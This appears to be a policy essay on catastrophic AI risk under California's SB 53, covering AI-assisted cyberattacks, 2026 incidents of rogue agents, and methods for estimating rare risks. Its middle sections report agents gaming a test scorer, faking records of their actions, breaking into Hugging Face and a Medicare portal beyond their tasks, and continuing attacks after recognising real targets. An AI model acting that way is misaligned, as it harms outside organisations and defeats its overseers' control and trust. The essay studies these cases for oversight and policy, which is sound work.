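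How much defenders' use of a model offsets the danger depends partly on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model finds 90 of them. If defenders use the model first and repair all 90, an attacker with the same model may find nothing, because the other ten are too hard for it. But if each search finds a random 90 percent of the flaws, the attacker will find about nine of the remaining ten. Flaws that are hard for one run of a model are probably hard for another, so defenders who go first should gain a good deal, though less than in the first case.

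After a flaw is found, customers still have to install the repair, and attackers can study a published repair to learn what was wrong. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to take systems offline if they can't repair or monitor them. That is realistic for an office laptop but much harder for a water plant's control equipment, which may be too old to update and too important to switch off. The organisations where an attack could do the most physical harm may therefore benefit least from better tools for finding flaws.

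Defenders also have limited time. Haigh cites AISI's finding that models anyone can download are 4 to 6 months behind the best ones. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. Haigh expects these models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Until downloadable models catch up, a developer can offer its strongest model to defenders first. Afterwards, restricting that model will do little to stop an attacker who has an equivalent one. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work.

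### Has an AI-assisted attack been catastrophic?

An attack carried out like the Zero Energy tests would probably meet SB 53's requirement that no human meaningfully supervises the model. The attacker would choose a target, start the model and come back the next day. Choosing the target is a form of direction, but it is hard to describe as supervision of what the model does over the next 15 hours.

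Many real cases are less clear. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A developer could argue that those decisions were meaningful supervision, and the state could reply that nobody reviewed the thousands of actions in between. The Act doesn't say how much human involvement is enough, so a court would have to decide.

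This gap matters because people still direct many attacks. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC regards human attackers combining AI models with ordinary hacking tools as an emerging threat. The attackers used old weaknesses and could have done the same things without AI, but the models made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. California's definition excludes such attacks if people closely supervise the model, but more attacks will meet the definition as models need less help.

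No AI-assisted attack made public by the start of December 2026 appears to have reached even California's severity threshold. The most prominent recent case is the late November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and welfare benefits. The department took online services down as a precaution but kept making payments, and said it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack AI-enabled. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Canada's government has also blamed AI-enabled attackers for an intrusion, but KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* finds that neither government has published its evidence.

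The answer could change as investigators learn more, because the full cost of an attack often isn't known for months and the victim's records may not show whether the attacker used a model. Even a much worse attack on the same department might not meet the definition. More than 20 million people receive its payments, and stopping them for a month would leave many unable to buy food or heat their homes. But a late pension may not count as damage to property, and officials would struggle to prove which deaths or serious injuries the delay had caused.

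## AI agents acting outside their developers' control

An AI agent is outside its developer's control when it takes actions that neither its developer nor its user authorised and that they cannot promptly stop. An agent that starts deleting the wrong files does not meet this definition if its user halts it a second later. Nor does an agent that attacks a bank on a criminal's orders, which is misuse because the user authorised the attack.

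People may be unable to stop an agent because they lack the means or because they don't know they need to. A developer can usually switch off an agent that runs on the developer's servers, but only after someone notices what the agent is doing and understands why it matters. In the best-documented cases from 2026, the developers were able to stop their agents but did so late.

Such failures can have three levels of severity. In a *contained breach*, people regain control and the harm stays below the severity line. A *catastrophic incident* crosses that line, even if people regain control within an hour. In a *permanent loss of control*, people can never again stop or correct the system. This might harm nobody on the day it happens, but people lose the ability to respond to whatever the system does later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses "loss of control" for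 cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. SB 53 uses the phrase more loosely, with no condition on how long the loss lasts.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym and intended each agent to work in isolation. Roughly 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the way the instructions required. Many agents with these impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead.

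OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

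Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied passwords and some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

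Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, it declined on 12 July because many agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and because it had produced no useful results about the scorer. When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation, which connected that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all known work using the research model and closely related models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

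Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal software store. Staff took the store offline, made repairs and restarted the cyber tests two days later.

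The attack clearly meets the first half of the definition. The agents were instructed to use only one specified flaw, and they described the attack in their written reasoning as out of scope and unethical. The second half is less clear-cut. OpenAI could have ended the test on 27 June, but it did not understand what the agents were doing. If "cannot stop" excluded that kind of failure, a developer with poor monitoring would almost never count as having lost control.

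### Anthropic's three breaches and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies and had been told they had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left a connection open.

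In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It copied passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real but continued the attack. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One system belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from it to get further into the company's network. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

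These cases fit the definition less well. Anthropic had ordered an attack on a different target, and the models had been given false information about where they were. Anthropic therefore considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This seems fair for most of the actions, but not for those Opus 4.7 took after recognising a real company. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos 5 went further than it should have even in a simulation.

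An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending and had not been given a hacking task. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026, dates the breach to 19 June, Australian time. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote one small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records or deleted anything.

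OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. It sent the warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

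### Which legal category the incidents fall in

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The table applies that category to the five episodes. All five were contained breaches. In each case, people could replace the stolen passwords and repair the systems, but could not undo the copying or reading of private information.

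| Episode | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Reversible? | Time until the developer noticed | Critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | None reported | Code run on 41 servers; private code, passwords and data copied | Mostly | 8 days to the first alert, 9 to make the connection | Disputed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None reported | Passwords copied; several hundred rows of live data exposed | Mostly | Up to about 3 months | Probably not |
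| Claude Mythos 5 | None reported | Harmful package run on 15 systems; a security company's network entered | Mostly | Up to about 3 months | Probably not |
| Anthropic's research model | None reported | One company's web application entered | Mostly | Up to about 3 months | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal | None reported | Internal files read; one test file written | Almost entirely | Up to 54 days | Probably not |

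Most of the ways to qualify require a death, an injury or harm above the catastrophic threshold. None of the five episodes meets those conditions, which leaves only the Act's deception test. That test requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The published accounts of Anthropic's breaches and the Medicare portal describe attacks on outsiders, with no clear attempt to deceive the developer.

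The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. LawAI, the think tank where Charlie Bullock works, thinks the attack may meet one or more parts of the deception test but is much less sure that it meets all of them. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of deception 16 days after the hearing. At least 96 agent transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions. All the fakes they found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automatic scorer, not human staff.

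A regulator could argue that the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls, and that OpenAI had designed ExploitGym to provoke hacking, not false records. OpenAI could answer that a scorer only measures performance. Even if the regulator won that argument, someone would still have to decide whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. People disagree about the incidents mainly on this point, so the legal category cannot settle the disagreement.

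New York's and Illinois's laws, like California's SB 53, require reports of critical safety incidents, but LawAI considers it far from clear that the breach triggered any of the three requirements. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks it was a mistake to choose SB 53, the narrower of the two. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI has since asked the state to expand the safeguards in SB 53.

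### Near misses or ordinary security failures?

Some people see the incidents as near misses that should raise estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" in an open letter, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve.

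The best argument for this view is that the agents' goal limited the harm more than any safeguard did. With administrator-level access, the agents could probably have deleted data or shut down services, but they had no reason to because they were looking for information about a scorer. A different goal could have led them to do much more damage before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

The spread of the attack is also worrying. During its busiest period, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in. Anthropic's breaches, by contrast, occurred in about 1 of every 23,500 runs it reviewed. An analyst who treated agents as independent and multiplied a rate like that by the number of agents would not have predicted an attack by 700 of them, because the agents' failures became strongly correlated once they could communicate.

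Others see these incidents as ordinary security failures that did limited harm. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. For comparison, a 2022 breach at the Australian insurer Medibank exposed the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million people.

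Supporters of this view can also point out that the models were running without the safeguards used in released products. OpenAI argues that its usual guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic argues that its own would have blocked the behaviour in its tests. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from every commercial chatbot. But developers deliberately switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, and they usually have to do this with their newest and most capable models before release, when they know least about them.

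There is less evidence that companies caught and corrected the failures than that the harm was limited. Anthropic found its breaches only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and the two victims it could reach at first had noticed nothing. At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

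Both views can be partly right. Suppose a catastrophe requires an agent to break out of its limits, then take steps that could kill many people, and then reach a system where those steps work. If an analyst had put the yearly chances of these at 10 percent, 1 percent and 1 percent, the estimated chance of a catastrophe would have been 1 in 100,000. After the summer of 2026, the analyst would have to raise the 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, which makes the total about 1 in 10,000, ten times higher but still small. The incidents are strong evidence that agents can break out, but much weaker evidence about whether they would do something deadly. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler takes a similar position on the two companies' July disclosures, which it thinks do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

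Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Wijk and colleagues say their investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Researchers could test this in a properly sealed simulation by giving the same models a goal they could reach only by doing something like cutting power to a hospital. If nearly all the agents refused, the incidents would look more like break-ins by software that has some limits. If most went ahead, as most did at Hugging Face, the case for treating the incidents as near misses would be much stronger.

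It is also unclear how training produced the behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some of its training took place while an earlier message board was available. If a few faulty training tasks taught the model to cheat with other agents, OpenAI can remove those tasks, but if any training that rewards persistence has this effect, the problem will probably return in later models. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to look for such causes and check whether a developer's planned remedies address them. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

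Anthropic's results are slight evidence for the more hopeful view, since its newest model was the only one that stopped when it recognised a real target. But the three models faced different situations, and Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from so few cases. A controlled comparison would run each model through the same simulation many times, introduce signs at some point that the target is real, and count how often the model stops.

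Investigators also face a practical limit on what they can learn. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

### Would a permanent loss of control have a point of no return?

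All the 2026 incidents ended with people in control. When OpenAI shut down the research model, its agents stopped, and Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a permanent loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without help. They also found that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss is. In the Hugging Face attack five months later, hundreds of agents worked together for days, which is an example of the improvement described in the report.

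A permanent loss of control would arguably be a discrete event. As long as people can switch off, isolate or retrain a system, they have another chance after each mistake. If they lose all of these options, there must have been a last moment when acting would have worked, even if nobody recognised it at the time.

Suppose a model copies its weights to 1,000 computers that its developer does not control. If the copies multiply by 5 percent a day and people find and remove 10 percent a day, the last copy disappears after about four months. If the copies multiply by 10 percent a day and people remove only 5 percent, there are a million copies after about five months. The moment when copies begin to spread faster than people can remove them is a point of no return only if people can't later speed up the removal, for instance by shutting down data centres or cutting network connections. To reach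 a point of no return, a system would therefore have to withstand a determined response as well as spread, and no incident so far has come close to testing whether one could.

The reply is that people would lose control through many steps, each of which they could reverse. A company might let agents write its software, then let them approve one another's changes, and later have them watch for misbehaviour. At first, it could undo any of these decisions within days. After several years, it might have no staff left who understood the system well enough to run it without the agents. No distinct event would mark the last day on which the company could have recovered. This argument is close to the accumulative hypothesis, but it concerns a loss of control rather than of social resilience.

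Events at OpenAI between May and July give this reply some support, because the attack followed weeks of smaller failures that staff could have acted on. But they also show that recoverable steps are less reassuring than they sound, because a single misunderstanding can make people miss every warning. If people have five chances to catch a problem and an independent 50 percent chance of succeeding each time, they miss all five only about 3 percent of the time. If there is also a 20 percent chance that nobody understands any of the signs, they miss all five at least 20 percent of the time. OpenAI's report describes something like this. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise in early July what the message board meant, although other staff had seen an agent using one in May.

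Faster AI research could also leave less time between steps. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California will need to prepare for AI that fully automates AI development, which might make AI improve very rapidly. If ten steps that would now take ten years took ten weeks, people would have much less chance to notice and reverse any of them, and the process might look like one event to anyone outside the company.

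Whether a permanent loss of control is a single-event catastrophe therefore depends on how it happens. A model that escapes with its weights and spreads belongs in the same category as nerve agents and attacks on power grids, because preventing the escape removes most of the danger. A developer can prepare for an escape with tighter security and a tested way to shut everything down. If people instead hand over control gradually, preventing any one step changes little. The remedy then is to keep enough skilled staff and independent systems to take control back, since a shutdown is of little use to a company that can no longer operate without its agents.

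SB 53 does not cover the early stages of either version well. An escaped model that had spread widely but injured nobody would not meet the Act's test for a loss of control. California would have a right to a report only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that met the Act's deception test, or once someone had been injured.

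## Estimating the probability of an event that has not happened

No documented AI-assisted attack or runaway agent has yet crossed even California's severity line, so analysts can't estimate the chance of such an event by counting past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Instead they test models, extrapolate from the results, multiply the probabilities of each stage in an attack, and ask experts. The EU's Code of Practice tells companies to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk but doesn't define the phrase. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what those methods are.

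### Clean test results

Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that it refuses all of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. In general, zero failures in *n* independent tests rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate above roughly 3/*n*.

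The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails less than 0.03 percent of the time. If users send 100 million similar requests a day, that limit allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to show that. The developer would need about 300 million clean tests to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

The real limit is often higher, because tests are rarely independent. If the 10,000 requests are 100 ideas, each reworded 100 times, and the model responds the same way to each rewording of an idea, the developer has in effect run 100 tests. The limit is then 3 percent, or 3 million failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real users' requests, but attackers look for requests that nobody tested.

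A success rate is hard to estimate from a few tests, even when some succeed. Anterola and colleagues point out that two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Similarly, ten years without an AI-assisted catastrophe would rule out only yearly probabilities above 26 percent.

The risk of a catastrophe also depends on what people do after a refusal fails, and most people who get a dangerous answer will do nothing with it. If one in a million of those 30,000 daily failures led to a serious attempt at an attack, there would be about 11 attempts a year. Testing the model cannot show what fraction of failures would actually lead to an attempt.

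### Extrapolating from the worst results

When a model passes every test, a developer can learn more by measuring how close it came to failing. A language model's answers vary, so it may refuse a prompt 999 times and comply on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. They measure it for a small set of prompts and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

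The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that for many distributions these points will lie close to a straight line. The method fits a line to the ten points and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

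For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 percent have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10<sup>4</sup>, and the worst prompt has a probability of 1 in 10<sup>3</sup>. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, with a tenfold increase in rarity. If this trend continues, the exponent falls to 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and to about 1.7 for the worst of 100,000, which is a probability of about 2 percent. Someone who tried that last prompt 50 times would have a nearly two in three chance of getting the forbidden answer at least once, although the developer may have seen only refusals.

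Jones and colleagues checked the method on prompts asking several Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the results.

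The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is much larger than these percentages suggest. If 72 percent of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. Many of the probabilities were so tiny that even errors of this size made little practical difference. Most of these tests also measured only the chance of producing one exact harmful sentence. A smaller experiment accepted any answer containing a key piece of information. In 75 percent of its cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

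The largest deployment in the study was at most a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to 100 million uses a day means extending the line by a factor of 100,000, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. The researchers also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model, which could make failures much more common than forecast.

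### Multiplying the stages of an attack

Engineers have long estimated the chance of unprecedented accidents by breaking them into smaller events that they can study. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large use of this approach for a complex system. Its analysts traced how equipment failures and operator mistakes could combine to damage a reactor, and estimated the probability of each event. Jackson and colleagues consider the approach a poor fit for language models without major changes, because it requires engineers to list the ways a system can fail. That is harder for a general-purpose model, which people can use for almost anything, than for a reactor with a known set of pumps and valves.

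The approach works better for attacks that have several stages. If an attack has six stages and the attacker has a 50 percent chance at each, the chance of completing all six is 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6 percent. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 90 percent raises the overall chance to only 2.8 percent, but a model that does so at all six raises it to 53 percent. A developer who tests one stage at a time could therefore miss most of the danger from a model that helps with every stage.

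The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance of success for attackers who have completed all the earlier stages. If experts instead give the average chance for all attackers, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and have a 90 percent chance at each of the six stages, while the other half have a 10 percent chance. The average at each stage is 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 1.6 percent again. But the skilled groups succeed 53 percent of the time and the others almost never, so the true rate is about 27 percent, 17 times higher.

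Simply multiplying the stage probabilities also underestimates the chance of a successful attack when attackers have more than one way to complete a stage. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the attacker fails only if all three fail, so the chance of completing the stage is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. With three routes at two of the six stages, the chance of completing the attack rises from 1.6 to 4.8 percent. Anterola and colleagues argue that obtaining a biological agent and releasing it can each be done in several ways, so an analyst who allows only one route for each will understate the risk. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how easily attackers could switch between routes.

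Two reasonable methods can give very different probabilities for the same chain of events. For an attack that takes over a large company's network, Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for each stage and got 8.4 percent. In AISI's simulated network, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, or 60 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since six successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 26 to 88 percent. The stage estimates came from a model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and the simulation had no active defenders. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the disagreement, and they use the 60 percent in their main calculation.

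Uncertainty about the stages can also make the mean estimate much higher than the median. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The mean is 3.4 percent, but the median is only 0.1 percent. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest on forecasting AI, Bates argues that "means are misleading" in such cases and that people should look at the whole range. The range shows how little the analyst knows, but calculating expected harm still requires the mean, because most of the danger comes from the possibility that 1 in 10 is right.

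### Asking experts

The figures for each stage often come from experts, who can also estimate the chance of the whole event directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters* (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

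The median expert put the annual probability of an event that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). The median was 1.25 percent in another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. These medians imply that the measures could remove almost 90 percent of the risk added to the 0.3 percent baseline.

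Oddly, a high test score raised the estimate slightly more than a world in which half of non-experts could make a virus. The gap is small and may be noise, or the experts may have thought that a model with that score would help trained people more. The figures are too rough to support fine comparisons. They also don't isolate the effect of the test score, because an AI that passed a hard virology test early would probably have many other new abilities, and some of the added risk would come from those.

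Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This shows that the experts misjudged the speed of progress, but it doesn't show whether 1.5 percent is too high or too low. They may have assumed that a model with that score would be more useful in practice than o3 was.

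Small changes in how analysts define the event can also make a large difference. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) combines expert estimates with historical cases to study epidemics caused by one person acting alone. Righetti assumes that AI helps another 10 percent of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which he equates to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average toll of about 1.4 million per epidemic. If the average toll were 100,000, the same rise in probability would give 850 more expected deaths a year. The result therefore depends as much on the severity estimate as on the probability, and experts have just as little data on severity.

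Malcolm Murray, Steve Barrett and colleagues used a more structured method for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of different attacks, each with estimates for the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage per successful attack. Nine security experts provided estimates for one of the models through a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale.

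In seven of the nine attack models, the AI systems of the time increased the total risk. The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, probably in part because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. The language models' estimates of the total risk were lower than the humans' and had less uncertainty. Nobody knows the right answers, so the lower uncertainty isn't evidence that the models' estimates were accurate.

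Errors in the four factors multiply. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, the total could be wrong by a factor of 81 when all the errors point the same way. A factor of about nine is more typical when the errors are independent. Murray, Barrett and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is harder when one expert calls a risk "high" and another calls it "moderate".

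### How one model reaches $67.9 billion

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used the same approach to estimate how much harm Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. They began with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI. They divided this among ten types of attack, from simple phishing to attacks on a whole country, and estimated how many extra attempts of each type AI would bring. To calculate each type's added harm, they multiplied the extra attempts by their chance of success and the average damage per success.

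For phishing, they began with 80 million attempts a year, a 10 percent success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, for a total of $80 billion a year. They assumed that AI would add 20 percent more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12 percent of these would succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. They applied the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. Applying it to the original 80 million as well would add another $16 billion.

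The table shows four of the ten types.

| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Average damage | Extra successes a year | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | 1.92 million | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware or network takeover at large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | 3,000 | $12 billion |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 35 | 1% | $500 million | 0.35 | $175 million |
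| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | 0.0024 | $7.2 million |
| All ten types | | | | | $67.9 billion |

The total is far above California's $1 billion severity threshold, but Anterola and colleagues warn that the two figures measure different things. The total is a yearly sum over millions of events, while the threshold applies to a single incident. About $49.65 billion of the total, or 73 percent, comes from low-skill crimes such as phishing and common malware, in which single incidents fall far below $1 billion.

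The total also depends little on the ability that makes people worry about catastrophes. According to Anterola and colleagues, a model that failed every attempt at AISI's simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year. A regulator who compared the yearly total with $1 billion would therefore treat a model that mainly helps with scams much like one that can take over a company's network.

A better comparison uses the model's own inputs, in which only two of the ten attack types cause more than $1 billion in damage on average: disruption of critical infrastructure and attacks on a whole country. Together they account for about 0.0026 extra successful attacks a year, or roughly a 1-in-380 yearly chance that AI adds such an attack. Even this comparison is unreliable, because some attacks cause far more damage than the average for their type. The inputs imply 0.35 extra supplier attacks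 a year, at an average of $500 million each. If one in five of those exceeded $1 billion, supplier attacks alone would add seven incidents of that size per century. Estimating the chance that an attack exceeds a given level of damage requires knowing how damage varies between attacks, and the model includes only the averages.

Anterola and colleagues assumed most of the inputs themselves, including the number of extra attempts and most of the success rates other than the 60 percent one, which comes from AISI's simulation. The $500 billion total comes from outside research but is uncertain by a factor of ten, and every result rises or falls with it. The researchers chose the baseline figures for the ten types so that they would add up to this total. The 73 percent share for low-skill crime is therefore a result of how they divided the total, and they say it should not count as an independent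 finding.

The baseline for the most severe attacks seems much too high. It implies that each year, without help from AI, about six successful infrastructure attacks cause $3 billion in losses each and roughly one attack on a whole country causes $10 billion. Only a few publicly known cyberattacks since 2017, including NotPetya and those on Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover, have caused losses above $1 billion. Others may have gone unreported, but about seven a year would be hard to miss.

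Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out the use of AI for defence, which would probably help most against common scams. If it prevented half of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. They estimate that limiting the model to vetted customers would cut the added harm to $320 million a year, but say they had no measurements of how well such vetting works.

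A model of cyber risk can improve as investigators count real attacks and insurers total their claims. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found no comparable record of the number of attempts, the chance of success or the number of deaths. Experts can make their estimates more careful and consistent, but nobody can check them against attacks that have not happened.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

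The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of this kind. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) is about human extinction, a far more extreme outcome than anything in California's definition. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that none of these is available for extinction caused by AI.

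Narayanan and Kapoor would accept an estimate of the risk from asteroids. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how people govern them. Without data or theory, Narayanan and Kapoor say, forecasters are guessing. They cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 percent, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero.

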